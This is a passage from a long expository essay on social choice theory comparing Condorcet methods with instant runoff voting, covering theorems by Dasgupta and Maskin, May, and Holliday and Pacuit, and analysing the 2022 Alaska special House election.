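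They chose five conditions. The first, which economists call the Pareto property, is that the rule must not elect Y if X is standing and every voter prefers X to Y. The rule must also treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, as in May's theorem, and satisfy Nash's version of independence. Finally, it must be decisive, picking exactly one winner except when voters split in certain exact proportions, such as half and half. The model assumes a very large electorate, in which such splits hardly ever happen.

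A domain is a set of rankings that voters might hold. A rule "works well" on a domain if it meets all five conditions whenever every voter's ranking comes from the domain. No rule works well on the domain of all possible rankings, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. But pairwise majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there isn't one, works well on some smaller domains, including the set of single-peaked rankings.

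Dasgupta and Maskin proved that if any rule works well on a domain, pairwise majority rule works well there too. Suppose another rule chooses a different winner, in an election without exact ties, on a domain where pairwise majority rule works well. They also proved that there is then some domain where pairwise majority rule works well and the other rule doesn't.

The proof first identifies when pairwise majority rule fails. The rule always meets the first four conditions, so it can fail only on decisiveness. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no exact ties, every candidate loses to someone, and following the losses from candidate to candidate eventually leads to a cycle of three, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so someone prefers both X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore ranks them X, Y, Z. By the same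 reasoning, other voters rank them Y, Z, X and Z, X, Y. Pairwise majority rule can therefore fail only on a domain that contains three rankings of this kind.

The next step is to show that no other rule works well on such a domain. Suppose that another rule does, and that it elects a candidate who has 80 per cent support against a single rival. Consider these two elections.

| Ranking | First election | Second election |
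|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 20% | 40% |
| Y, Z, X | 20% | 20% |
| Z, X, Y | 60% | 40% |

In the first election, X can't win, because if Y withdrew, X would lose to Z by 80 to 20. Y can't win either, because if Z withdrew, Y would lose to X by 80 to 20. Z must therefore win, and independence requires Z to still win if X withdrew and only Y remained. Since 60 per cent prefer Z to Y, 60 per cent beats 40 per cent under this rule.

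In the second election, X would lose to Z by 60 to 40 and Y would lose to X by 80 to 20, so Z must win again. But now only 40 per cent prefer Z to Y, so the rule also lets 40 per cent beat 60 per cent. It can't do both while treating voters and candidates equally. If the rule starts by letting 20 per cent beat 80 per cent, the same steps lead to a similar contradiction. The full proof divides the voters into enough groups to avoid any proportions at which the rule is allowed to tie.

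The converse concerns a rule that elects Y when X is the Condorcet winner. If the rule breaks independence on that domain, it doesn't work well there. If it respects independence, it must also choose Y when only X and Y stand, so it lets a minority (say 40 per cent) beat a majority. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters rank the candidates Z, Y, X, another 20 per cent rank them Z, X, Y and the other 40 per cent rank them X, Z, Y. Under this rule, Y would beat X and X would beat Z, each with only 40 per cent support. Y can't win because everyone prefers Z. The rule therefore has no possible winner, while pairwise majority rule elects Z and can never produce a cycle with these three rankings.

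Other rules need more agreement among the voters. Plurality works well only if, among any three candidates, there is one whom nobody likes best. The Borda count works well only if, among any three, there is one whom all voters rank in the same position, whether best, middle or worst. Pairwise majority rule needs neither condition. It works well when rankings are single-peaked, and also when, among any three candidates, there is one whom nobody ranks in the middle. Dasgupta and Maskin think the 2002 French presidential election came close to this second case, because polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates.

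The theorem depends heavily on independence. Without that condition, the comparison would favour plurality and the Borda count, because they meet the other four conditions on every domain, whereas pairwise majority rule is not decisive when there are cycles. The theorem also compares sets of possible rankings without accounting for how often real voters hold them.

Equal treatment of voters and of options also matters. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin 1998), an earlier draft, considered rules that rank all the options. With a weaker condition in place of equal treatment of voters, rules that give some people more votes did as well as majority rule. With a form of independence in place of equal treatment of options, the robust rule was a unanimity rule with a fixed order of precedence among the options. In an election to office, there is little reason to give up either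 kind of equality.

The 2020 paper adds the condition that no voter or group of voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Any rule that meets this condition and the original five on a domain must be pairwise majority rule. The result assumes that voters who misreport still submit rankings from the domain. If they can submit any ranking, they might create a cycle, so Dasgupta and Maskin add a way of choosing a winner when that happens.

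### Candidates on a line

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a Condorcet winner exists when preferences are single-peaked. Foley and Maskin give a short proof. They place the candidates on a line from left to right, order the voters by the position of their favourites, and call the middle voter's favourite M. More than half the voters then have M or someone to M's left as their favourite, and more than half have M or someone to M's right.

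Voters whose favourite is M or someone to M's left like candidates less the further right they are from that favourite, so they prefer M to any rival on M's right. These voters are more than half the electorate, so M wins. By the same reasoning, M beats every rival on the left. With an odd number of voters, there is always a middle voter. With an even number, the two middle voters might have different favourites, in which case those candidates can tie.

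In the 40-35-25 election, the order along the line is A, C, B. The 65 voters whose favourite is A or C prefer C to B, and the 60 voters whose favourite is B or C prefer C to A.

The theorem uses only the order of the candidates, so C could be close to A, close to B or far from both. It shows that C is the middle voter's favourite, but not that most voters regard C as a good compromise.

### May's theorem with ranked ballots

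Goodin and List extended May's theorem to plurality by supposing that each voter names a single candidate. When voters rank the candidates instead, many rules satisfy May's conditions, including every points system that gives more points for a higher place.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Y | X | Z |
| 2 | X | Z | Y |
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
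| 1 | Z | Y | X |

X and Y have three first preferences each, but X has three second preferences and Y has two, so X gets more points than Y under any such system. Yet four of the seven voters prefer Y to X, so Y would win if Z withdrew, even though Z had no chance of winning.

Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, take this example from the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn. To exclude such reversals, they add the condition that removing losing candidates must not change the set of winners. They also adapt May's positive responsiveness. If A and B tie and one voter moves A from below B to above B, then A must remain a winner, B must stop being one, and no new winners may be added.

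They proved that when there is a Condorcet winner and no voter is indifferent between candidates, only the rule that elects the Condorcet winner meets all the conditions. Suppose that C is the Condorcet winner but the rule chooses only X. If every candidate except C and X is removed, X must still win, but by May's theorem C must win that contest. The rule might instead choose several candidates other than C in a tie. In that case, the proof moves tied candidates up individual voters' rankings without moving them past C. This shrinks the tie without changing C's head-to-head results, until so few winners remain that the same contradiction appears.

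With at least four voters and three candidates, no rule meets the conditions if they must also hold in elections that have no Condorcet winner but where a single voter could create one by moving one candidate up. The theorem therefore supports electing a Condorcet winner when there is one, but it doesn't determine whom to elect when there isn't.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, use different conditions to give a fuller answer for three candidates. They still require equal treatment of voters and candidates. They also require that if one voter moves a winning or tied candidate from last place to first, that candidate must win outright. Finally, they add positive involvement, meaning that an extra voter who ranks a winner first must not make that winner lose.

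They also limit the effect of spoilers. If A would be the only winner without B, and A beats B head to head, then B's entry must not make both of them lose. Two technical conditions require that a winner still win after the electorate is doubled, or after one voter is added for each possible ranking.

Any rule that satisfies all these conditions must choose a minimax winner when there are three candidates. Minimax looks at each candidate's worst head-to-head defeat, measured by the difference in votes, and elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so minimax elects one whenever one exists. Otherwise, it elects the candidate who would need the fewest extra supporters to become one.

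The cyclic version of the 40-35-25 election, in which B's 35 voters rank A second and C last, shows how positive involvement narrows the choice. A loses to B by 20 votes, B loses to C by 30, and C loses to A by 50, so minimax elects A. Suppose another rule elects C, and then 21 new voters arrive who rank the candidates C, A, B. A now beats B by 61 to 60 and C by 75 to 46. A is now the Condorcet winner, so Holliday and Pacuit's conditions require it to win. C would then have lost because it gained 21 supporters, which violates positive involvement. Excluding B takes a longer argument.

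Holliday and Pacuit note that other sets of conditions lead to plurality, the Borda count or instant runoff, and leave open which set is best. The fact that a rule is the only one to satisfy some list of conditions is therefore weak evidence for it. But several of the pairwise view's conditions are hard to give up, especially the idea that a losing candidate shouldn't change who wins, and this supports the view.

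### Majorities and the right answer

Condorcet had another reason for comparing candidates in pairs. As in his jury theorem, he supposed that voters are trying to judge which candidate is best and sometimes make mistakes. He argued that a candidate who beats every other is the most likely to be best.

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that this claim is not strictly true, because the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. But Condorcet did find a correct method for a slightly different problem, identifying the most likely ranking of all the options.

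Suppose that there is a correct ranking, that all rankings are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and that each voter independently has a chance *p*, greater than 1/2, of being right about any pair. If a proposed ranking is correct and agrees with *k* of the voters' *n* judgments about pairs, the probability of those judgments is proportional to *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. This grows with *k*, so the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most judgments. In Condorcet's 60-voter example, that ranking is C, B, A, which agrees with 41 + 37 + 35 = 113 of the 180 judgments.

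When there is a Condorcet winner, the most likely ranking puts that candidate first, but that candidate may not be the one most likely to be best. In the seven-voter example, Y beats both X and Z by 4 to 3, and X beats Z by 6 to 1. The table shows how many of the 21 judgments agree with each ranking.

| Ranking | Agreeing judgments |
|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 14 |
| X, Y, Z | 13 |
| X, Z, Y | 12 |
| Y, Z, X | 9 |
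| Z, Y, X | 8 |
| Z, X, Y | 7 |

The most likely ranking puts Y first. But both of the rankings that put X first are fairly likely, while almost all of Y's chance of being the best candidate comes from one ranking. If voters are right about each pair 55 per cent of the time, X, who is also the Borda winner, has a 44 per cent chance of being the best candidate and Y has a 40 per cent chance. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, Y is slightly more likely to be the best. The best estimate therefore depends on how reliable the voters are, which nobody can infer from the ballots with much confidence.

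Plurality can also be good at finding the right answer. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the jury theorem to plurality voting with any number of options. They proved that if each voter is more likely to vote for the correct option than for any other, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the electorate grows. If there are three options, and each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct one and 35 and 25 per cent chances of choosing the others, plurality is right about 69 per cent of the time with 101 voters and 96.5 per cent with 1,001. They concluded from their calculations that the common rules perform almost equally well once there are more than about 50 voters.

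The idea that voting is a search for truth therefore gives the pairwise view only modest support. If millions of people were making independent and fairly reliable guesses about the same fact, plurality and head-to-head comparisons would almost always pick the same winner. When a large election has the 40-35-25 pattern, a more likely explanation is that voters want different things. The pairwise view then depends on the arguments about majorities and independence.

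### Contests that nobody held

One objection is that a Condorcet winner's head-to-head victories are hypothetical. In the 40-35-25 election, nobody asked voters to choose between only C and A. A real contest would have had its own campaign, and some people might have changed their minds or stayed at home. Voters may also have thought carefully about their first preference and much less about the order of the others.

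The objection also applies to instant runoff. Officials work out B's 60 to 40 win over A in the final round from rankings too, and C's 60 to 40 win over A comes from the same ballots. Only a two-round system holds an actual final, and only for one pair. Someone who accepts B's victory under instant runoff can't consistently dismiss C's victories as imaginary, though they might have other reasons for preferring B.

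Voters could also choose between each pair directly. Foley and Maskin leave open whether people would prefer such a ballot to a ranking, and Holliday and Pacuit's theorem holds for either kind of ballot. Condorcet complained that comparing every pair takes a long time. The number of pairs rises from three with three candidates to 45 with ten.

The objection is much stronger when there are no rankings. Foley estimates that 25 Republican senators first won their seats after beating a primary opponent whom a majority of general-election voters would have preferred. Dasgupta and Maskin say that Marine Le Pen, who reached the runoff of the 2017 French presidential election, would almost certainly have lost head-to-head to François Fillon, who was eliminated in the first round. Both claims rest on inferences about what voters would have done, though they may be right. Even when there are ranked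 ballots, they come from elections held under other rules. Foley and Maskin point out that under a Condorcet method people might vote differently and different candidates might run.

### Several majorities or one

The other objection, from the first-preference view, is that a Condorcet winner's separate majorities don't add up to a single majority. In the 40-35-25 election, one majority prefers C to A and another prefers C to B, but only 25 voters prefer C to both.

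Condorcet modeled his method on the way an assembly deals with a complicated decision. He wanted members to vote on each simple proposition within the decision, rather than only on the final result. An assembly can adopt one clause of a bill with one majority and the next clause with another. In the same way, "C is better than A" and "C is better than B" can each have majority support, even if few people belong to both majorities.

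The comparison has a weakness, since separate votes can produce inconsistent results. Guilbaud explains that a voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but majorities need not follow this rule. In his version of Condorcet's cyclic example, each of three judgments has a majority, but no voter agrees with all three. When there is a Condorcet winner, the majority judgments about that candidate are at least consistent, since they all favour the same person.

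The separate majorities show that, for each rival, more voters want to keep C than to switch to that rival. They don't show that a single group of more than half the voters chose C. But requiring such a group wouldn't help A or B either. A's largest group of supporters is 40 voters. 60 voters prefer B to A, but 25 of them prefer C to B.

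## The view that a winner needs a mandate from committed supporters

No candidate in the 40-35-25 election was the first choice of more than half the voters, so people who hold the mandate view accept a winner whose real supporters are a minority. They ask how many voters positively wanted each candidate to win, and on that test C, with 25 first preferences, comes last. The writers who have developed this view mostly defend instant runoff, which elects B.

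The case for this view combines three claims. The first is that voters haven't chosen a candidate merely because they dislike the others more. The second is that whoever governs needs a base of active supporters. The third is that voters who have a serious contender of their own should not decide a comparison between two other candidates. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

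### Preferred but not necessarily liked

In the FairVote article *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, Slatky argues that a majority may prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival only because it dislikes that candidate less. Slatky agrees that in a two-candidate election the candidate whom more people prefer should win, and sees why people extend this to three candidates, since a football team that wins every match is the best team. But Slatky argues that a football match always has two sides, whereas candidates in an election compete with several opponents at once.

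A's 40 voters may dislike C, although their rankings can't show it. But other winners may also depend on voters who dislike them. B wins the instant runoff with the help of C's 25 voters, who may see B as the lesser evil. Even with two candidates, the winner may depend on people who dislike both, and Slatky doesn't question that winner's right to office.

Slatky also describes an electorate in which a liberal and a conservative each have 40 to 50 per cent of first preferences, and a moderate has 10 to 15 per cent and is everyone else's second choice. The moderate is the Condorcet winner unless one of the others gets more than half of first preferences. Slatky suggests that the 80 to 90 per cent of voters on the two sides would rather their own candidate had some chance of winning than none.

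Those voters don't all want the same thing, however, so each side's chance of getting its favourite comes with a chance of getting its least favourite. If a voter values the favourite at 1, the least favourite at 0 and the moderate at *m*, and the two sides are equally likely to win, the gamble is worth 1/2. It is better than a certain win for the moderate only if *m* is below 1/2. Slatky's argument therefore works if most voters think the moderate is closer to their worst outcome than to their best. That may be true in some divided electorates, but the voters' rankings would be the same if it were false.

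Slatky also worries that a Condorcet method always elects moderates, when voters sometimes want a leader who will move the centre, such as Franklin Roosevelt or Ronald Reagan. But a candidate with more than half of the first preferences is always the Condorcet winner, however far from the centre they stand, and Roosevelt and Reagan won more than half of the popular vote in every presidential election they won. The Condorcet criterion is an obstacle to such a leader only if they have not yet persuaded a majority to prefer them to the moderate.

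### A base of active supporters

The claim about governing can hold even if voters like the Condorcet winner, because C may be acceptable to nearly everyone and still have too few people who will defend C's decisions when they become unpopular. In *The Australian Vote*, Morton (2025) finds a version of this idea in the writings of John Stuart Mill and Thomas Hare, the British lawyer who devised a system of transferable votes in 1857. On Morton's reading, instant runoff balances how candidates compare with each other against whether enough voters place the winner high on their ballots.

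Morton proves that instant runoff can pass over a Condorcet winner only if that candidate never reaches more than a third of the votes, including transfers. A candidate with more than a third can't be last when three remain, and a Condorcet winner who reaches the final two wins. So a Condorcet winner who loses has, in Morton's phrase, been "beaten into third place" by two others with more committed support.

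Instant runoff sets no minimum size for a candidate's base. If the last three candidates have 49, 26 and 25 votes, the one with 26 reaches the final and can win if the other 25 votes transfer to them. If the three have 34, 34 and 32, the one with 32 is eliminated. Instant runoff can therefore elect someone with a smaller base than a candidate it would eliminate in another election. Someone who believes that a governor needs, say, 30 per cent of first preferences could set that requirement directly, but it would sometimes disqualify the winner of an instant runoff too.

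Morton also argues that a Condorcet winner with few first preferences has an unstable claim, and gives the example of a candidate whom everybody ranks second.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference | Fourth preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 35 | B | C | D | A |
| 25 | D | C | B | A |

C beats every rival head to head, but B would become the Condorcet winner if 16 of D's 25 voters moved B above C. C's position depends on how a few voters rank candidates other than their favourite. But B's victory under instant runoff is no more secure. B beats A by 60 to 40 in the last round only because D's voters rank B above A, and A would win by 51 to 49 if 11 of them reversed that order.

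A more practical argument is about how candidates campaign. Dennis (2008), in *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet*, imagines two well-known candidates, A and B, who spend the campaign attacking each other, while the little-known C says almost nothing.

In an election with 100 voters, 49 rank A first, 48 rank B first, and 3 rank C first. All of A's and B's supporters rank C second, so C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48. Dennis doubts that C would win a real contest against either of them, because C would then have to take positions, and voters might discover unpopular views or a history of corruption. Instant runoff eliminates C immediately, because a candidate must give a good number of voters a reason to rank them first in order to survive.

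The danger is greatest when nobody expects C to win. If C had a serious chance under a Condorcet method, A and B would both have good reason to tell voters about C's flaws.

Dennis has another example in which a candidate without a base wins because voters misreport their preferences. In their true rankings, 46 voters rank A, B, C; 44 rank B, A, C; five rank C, A, B; and five rank C, B, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 51 to 49. If B's 44 supporters falsely rank A last, C beats A by 54 to 46, which creates a cycle. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, would then choose B. But if A's 46 supporters respond by ranking B last, C also beats B, by 56 to 44. C becomes the apparent Condorcet winner, although 90 of the 100 voters actually consider C the worst candidate.

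Instant runoff elects A whether or not either group does this, because it never uses the lower preferences of A's and B's supporters. This is the best practical reason for requiring some first preferences. Its weight depends on whether tens of voters in every hundred would risk ranking the candidate they dislike most above their main opponent.

### Core and broad support in Alaska

The mandate view attracted more attention after Alaska first used instant runoff, in the August 2022 special election for its only US House seat. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat; Sarah Palin, a Republican former governor endorsed by Donald Trump; and Nick Begich, a more traditional Republican. In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) compiled the rankings from the state's ballot records, leaving out write-in candidates.

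| First preference | Second preference | Third preference | Ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | Begich | Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | Begich | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | none | 23,747 |
| Palin | Begich | Peltola | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | Begich | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | none | 21,272 |
| Begich | Palin | Peltola | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | Palin | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | none | 11,290 |

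Peltola had 75,799 first preferences (40.2 per cent), Palin 58,973 (31.3 per cent) and Begich 53,810 (28.5 per cent). Begich was eliminated first. Palin received 27,053 of his ballots and Peltola 15,467, and Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026. But voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, so he was the Condorcet winner and Palin, who lost to both, was the Condorcet loser.

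Critics of the result argued that a voting system should elect the candidate who beats each opponent head-to-head, as Begich did. Hill (2022) replied in *Alaska Election Results Show Why Condorcet Is Obsolete* that this was the wrong standard. In Hill's terms, Peltola had the most core support, from people who preferred her to all the other contenders, while Begich had the most broad support, from people who preferred him to one opponent or the other. *The Story Your Ballot Doesn’t Tell* (2026), an American Mathematical Society column, similarly describes Begich as having broad support without enough "intensity of first-choice preference".

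The phrase "core support" can mislead, because first preferences measure how many people like a candidate best, not how strongly they do, and so are at most indirect evidence of commitment. Some of Peltola's 75,799 voters may have been lukewarm about all three candidates, and some of the 81,456 people who ranked Begich second may have been enthusiastic about him.

### The core support criterion

*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) turned Hill's contrast into a formal criterion. Two of its four authors work for FairVote, and a third is Dennis. The four accept that a candidate should finish above another only if more voters prefer that candidate, but they disagree with Condorcet about which voters to count.

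Their criterion applies to a ranking of all the candidates from first to last. Instant runoff produces such a ranking if the first candidate eliminated is placed last, the next second-last, and so on. In Alaska the ranking was Peltola, Palin, Begich.

The next step is to separate major candidates from minor ones relative to a given candidate Y. The major candidates are Y and everyone ranked above Y, and the minor candidates are those ranked below Y. Relative to Begich, all three Alaskan candidates were major. Relative to Palin, Peltola and Palin were major and Begich was minor.

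A ranking meets the core support criterion if, for every pair of candidates, the higher-placed candidate X beats the lower-placed candidate Y in a restricted comparison. In this comparison, the candidates who are minor relative to Y are crossed out. A ballot then counts for X if X is at the top and for Y if Y is, and it doesn't count if another major candidate is at the top. The voters whose ballots count for X are X's core support relative to Y.

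In Alaska, the choice of ballots reverses two of the three contests.

| Contest | Core support only | Every ballot with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola and Palin | Peltola, 91,266 to 86,026 | Peltola, 91,266 to 86,026 |
| Peltola and Begich | Peltola, 75,799 to 53,810 | Begich, 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Palin and Begich | Palin, 58,973 to 53,810 | Begich, 101,217 to 63,618 |

The criterion excludes Palin's voters from the contest between Peltola and Begich because they preferred another major candidate to both. It excludes Peltola's voters from the contest between Palin and Begich for the same reason. It counts Begich's voters in the contest between Peltola and Palin because Begich was minor relative to Palin. In the 40-35-25 election, it excludes A's 40 voters from the contest between B and C, so B beats C by 35 to 25 instead of losing by 65 to 35.

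Hyman and colleagues proved that instant runoff is the only method that meets the criterion. The proof starts with the candidate in last place, Y. Nobody is below Y, so every candidate is major relative to Y, and a ballot counts in a contest between X and Y only if it ranks one of them first. Y must lose all these contests, so Y must have the fewest first preferences and is therefore the candidate instant runoff eliminates first.

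Only Y is minor relative to Z, the candidate in second-last place, so the criterion crosses out Y and gives each of Y's ballots to the next candidate on it. Z must then have the fewest votes of the remaining candidates, so instant runoff eliminates Z second. Repeating the argument up to the winner gives the whole ranking. Leaving ties aside, each set of ballots has exactly one ranking that meets the criterion, and it is the one that instant runoff produces.

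### Who counts as a serious contender

The definition looks circular because the ranking determines which candidates are major, and their status determines which ballots count, but those ballots are supposed to justify the ranking. If a method could meet the criterion just by classifying its winner's rivals as minor, the criterion would rule out nothing.

The uniqueness proof answers this objection. A ranking must satisfy the criterion under its own division into major and minor candidates, and only one ranking can. In Alaska, for example, the Condorcet ranking is Begich, Peltola, Palin. Because Palin is last, all three candidates are major relative to her, so only first preferences count between her and Begich. Palin wins that contest by 58,973 to 53,810, but the ranking puts her below Begich, so it fails the criterion. The other four alternatives fail too.

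But because the criterion is equivalent to instant runoff, it can't be an independent reason to use that method. Someone who doubts that the candidate with the fewest first preferences should be eliminated will doubt the criterion for the same reason. The proof is useful because it shows that defenders of instant runoff have to justify leaving some voters out of some comparisons.

The supposed justification was that voters with a serious contender of their own should not decide between two others. Begich was a serious contender in the ordinary sense, since he was only 5,163 votes behind Palin, or 2.7 per cent of the ballots. Yet his voters' lower preferences counted in the contest between Peltola and Palin, and reduced Peltola's lead from 16,826 votes to 5,240. Applying the principle to them as well would have meant counting only first preferences in every contest.

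This would not have changed the winner in Alaska, but it would change the winner of the 40-35-25 election. If A, B and C are all serious contenders, the principle gives C's 25 voters no say between A and B, so A wins by 40 to 35. Applied strictly, the principle leads to plurality voting. Instant runoff avoids this only because it treats the last-placed candidate at each stage as no longer serious, even one with 32 per cent of the vote.

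Hyman and colleagues report that 79 per cent of Begich's voters ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 per cent of Peltola's and 64 per cent of Palin's. They take this as consistent with Begich's voters being more willing to support someone else. But the gap is modest, and most voters in all three groups gave a second preference. Voters may also have ranked fewer candidates because they expected their favourite to reach the final. FairVote gives this explanation for Alaska's 2024 House election, where 57 per cent of those who backed either of two minor candidates ranked more than one person, a far higher share than among supporters of the two leading candidates.

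### Parties and freedom of association

The main defence of the exclusions appeals to freedom of association, which includes the freedom not to associate. Political parties often let only their members choose a nominee, and a group of legislators lets only its members choose its leader. Few people think either practice violates majority rule. Hyman and colleagues think that leaving out Peltola's voters in Alaska let Republicans choose between Palin and Begich without interference from Democrats.

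The comparison with a party primary fairly describes what happened. In *Total Vote Runoff*, Foley (2023) thinks Palin's lead over Begich in first preferences suggests that she would have won an ordinary Republican primary and then faced Peltola, as she did in the last round of the count. Foley imagines a similar 2022 Senate race in Ohio between the Democrat Tim Ryan, the Trump-endorsed J.D. Vance, and the retiring Republican senator Rob Portman.

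| Percentage of voters | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ryan | Portman |
| 35 | Vance | Portman |
| 18 | Portman | Vance |
| 7 | Portman | Ryan |

Portman would beat Ryan by 60 to 40 and Vance by 65 to 35. Instant runoff eliminates him and elects Vance over Ryan by 53 to 47, the same margin as in their real election. Foley sees this as the defect of instant runoff, because voters get a third candidate on the ballot but the same result as if a Republican primary had removed him.

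The comparison is weaker as a justification. A primary chooses who will represent a party, and a general election chooses who will represent everyone, so Peltola's voters had as much at stake in the choice between Palin and Begich as anyone else. Alaska had also replaced party primaries with a single nonpartisan one that sends up to four candidates to the general election. The count also doesn't depend on voters' party, so a Democrat who ranked Palin first would have counted in the supposedly Republican contest.

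The contest between Peltola and Begich is even harder to describe as a primary, because they belonged to different parties. Hyman and colleagues suggest that excluding Palin's voters from this contest let people who opposed Trump choose without interference from his supporters. Begich's voters are therefore treated as Republicans in one comparison and as opponents of Trump in the other. In a closed primary, a party decides to keep outsiders out. Begich's and Peltola's supporters had no association to make that decision, and 34,049 of Palin's voters had marked Begich second, which suggests that they wanted a say.

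Other elections don't fit the comparison. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, where instant runoff did not elect the Condorcet winner, the three leading candidates came from three different parties. C in the 40-35-25 election could be an independent with no connection to A or B.

Hyman and colleagues reply that whether to count every voter depends on what a society regards as proper in a particular contest, and that ranked ballots alone can't settle this. They conclude that instant runoff may be preferable in some circumstances, including Alaska's. This limited claim is reasonable, but instant runoff excludes voters in the same way in every election, even those where no party or other group has a claim to choose by itself. The argument from association would support a rule that left voters out only where such a group existed.

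### A majority of which ballots?

Both sides in the argument over Alaska have claimed a majority for their candidate. Otis, in *Alaska election results show ranked choice voting continues to work well*, states that winners under the system always have a majority of final-round votes. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) states that a majority of voters preferred Begich to Peltola. Each statement is true only if the total excludes people who expressed no preference between the two candidates.

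Of the 188,582 ballots, 11,290 ranked only Begich and were exhausted when he was eliminated. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, calculated that Peltola's 91,266 votes were 51.5 per cent of the remaining ballots but 48.4 per cent of all the ballots. Similarly, the 87,859 voters who preferred Begich to Peltola were 52.5 per cent of those who ranked one above the other, but only 46.6 per cent of all the ballots, because 21,272 people ranked only Palin. Begich had more than half of all the ballots against Palin, with 53.7 per cent, but Peltola did not reach half against either opponent.

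In Alaska, more voters are known to have preferred Begich to Peltola than Peltola to Begich, but they were not a majority of the people who voted. This weakens a common criticism of the result, which Foley (2026) repeats in *Bracket Voting*, that electing anyone but the Condorcet winner overrides a majority.

Complete rankings might have given Peltola a majority against Palin, and Begich a majority against Peltola. Peltola needed 3,026 of the 11,290 exhausted ballots, or 27 per cent, to pass half of the total. Among Begich's voters who ranked a second candidate, 36 per cent chose Peltola over Palin. Begich needed 6,433 of the 21,272 ballots that ranked only Palin, or 30 per cent. Among Palin's voters who ranked a second candidate, 90 per cent chose Begich over Peltola. If the missing preferences had divided in the same proportions, Peltola would have had 50.6 per cent against Palin, and Begich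 56.8 per cent against Peltola.

People who leave a ranking blank may differ from those who complete it, so these figures are only a rough guide. Some may have been indifferent, or unwilling to help either remaining candidate. Others may have expected their favourite to survive. Palin's voters who expected this were right, and their lower preferences would not have mattered under the rules in force. Blanks on their ballots are therefore weaker evidence of indifference than blanks on the ballots of Begich's voters, which affected the final count.

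Morton notes that some versions of instant runoff require voters to rank all or nearly all the candidates. If every valid ballot has a complete ranking, the winner always finishes with more than half of the valid ballots. This prevents exhausted ballots, but it doesn't give the winner a larger mandate, because some of the added preferences come from voters who would rather not have expressed them.

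Someone who measures a mandate by core support shouldn't rely much on the final-round figure. Peltola's core support among the three contenders was 40.2 per cent, and the rest of her final total came from people who preferred Begich. If second preferences can show that a majority chose Peltola over Palin, it is hard to deny that they also show something about Begich's support. To be consistent, a defender of mandates should say that nobody in Alaska had a majority of core support, and that Peltola had the best claim because she had the most.

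### When more support makes a candidate lose

That claim has its own problem because instant runoff isn't monotonic, meaning that a winner can lose if some voters move them higher on their ballots. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that Alaska's election shows this. If 5,164 of Palin's voters had put Peltola first instead, Palin would have had 53,809 first preferences, one fewer than Begich. Palin would then have been eliminated, and Begich could have beaten Peltola in the final round.

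Whether Begich won would depend on which voters had switched. If all 5,164 had originally ranked only Palin, he would beat Peltola by 87,859 to 84,615. If all of them had ranked Begich second, he would lose their support against Peltola, and she would win by 84,615 to 82,695. Graham-Squire and McCune specify 6,000 voters who had ranked only Palin, and Peltola then loses by 87,859 to 85,451. She would have lost if any number of such voters from 5,164 to 8,407 had switched.

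Suppose that one of A's voters in the 40-35-25 election instead puts C first and A second, so that A has 39 first preferences, B has 35 and C has 26. C still goes out and B still wins by 60 to 40. Now suppose that 14 of A's voters decide that B is the best candidate. B has 49, C has 26 and A has 25, so A goes out. A's remaining voters prefer C to B, and C wins by 51 to 49. B lost the election by gaining 14 supporters, because their switch eliminated A, whom B would have beaten, and left B facing C in the final.

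Morton worked out exactly when this can happen with three candidates and complete rankings. One condition is that each candidate has more than a quarter of the first preferences. In the original 40-35-25 election, C has exactly a quarter, so this cannot happen to B. A would have to lose 16 voters to B to fall below C, and B would then have 51 first preferences and win at once. The Alaska election met the condition, since Begich had 28.5 per cent.

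Voters can also get a better result by not voting. Graham-Squire and McCune consider 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. If they had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. By voting, they helped elect the candidate they liked least. Clelland adds that people had heard they could safely rank Palin first because their vote would pass to Begich if she was eliminated. But Palin reached the final round, so officials never counted their second preferences.

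Palin was also a spoiler, in that Begich would have won instead of Peltola if she had withdrawn. Graham-Squire and McCune compare this to people choosing Begich over Peltola, then switching to Peltola when told that Palin is also available. Hyman and colleagues answer that Palin was far from irrelevant, because her supporters had no claim to decide between Begich and Peltola while she was a major candidate, but would have had one without her.

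They give a similar answer about monotonicity. If supporters of a minor candidate can influence the contest between two major ones, but supporters of another major candidate cannot, then a candidate who rises from minor to major takes that influence away from their own voters. Failures of monotonicity are therefore an unavoidable drawback of the principle. Graham-Squire and McCune add that they knew of only two earlier cases in American elections, and that keeping instant runoff is reasonable despite this one. Few voters could exploit such a failure, since they would need to predict the order of elimination to within a few per cent.

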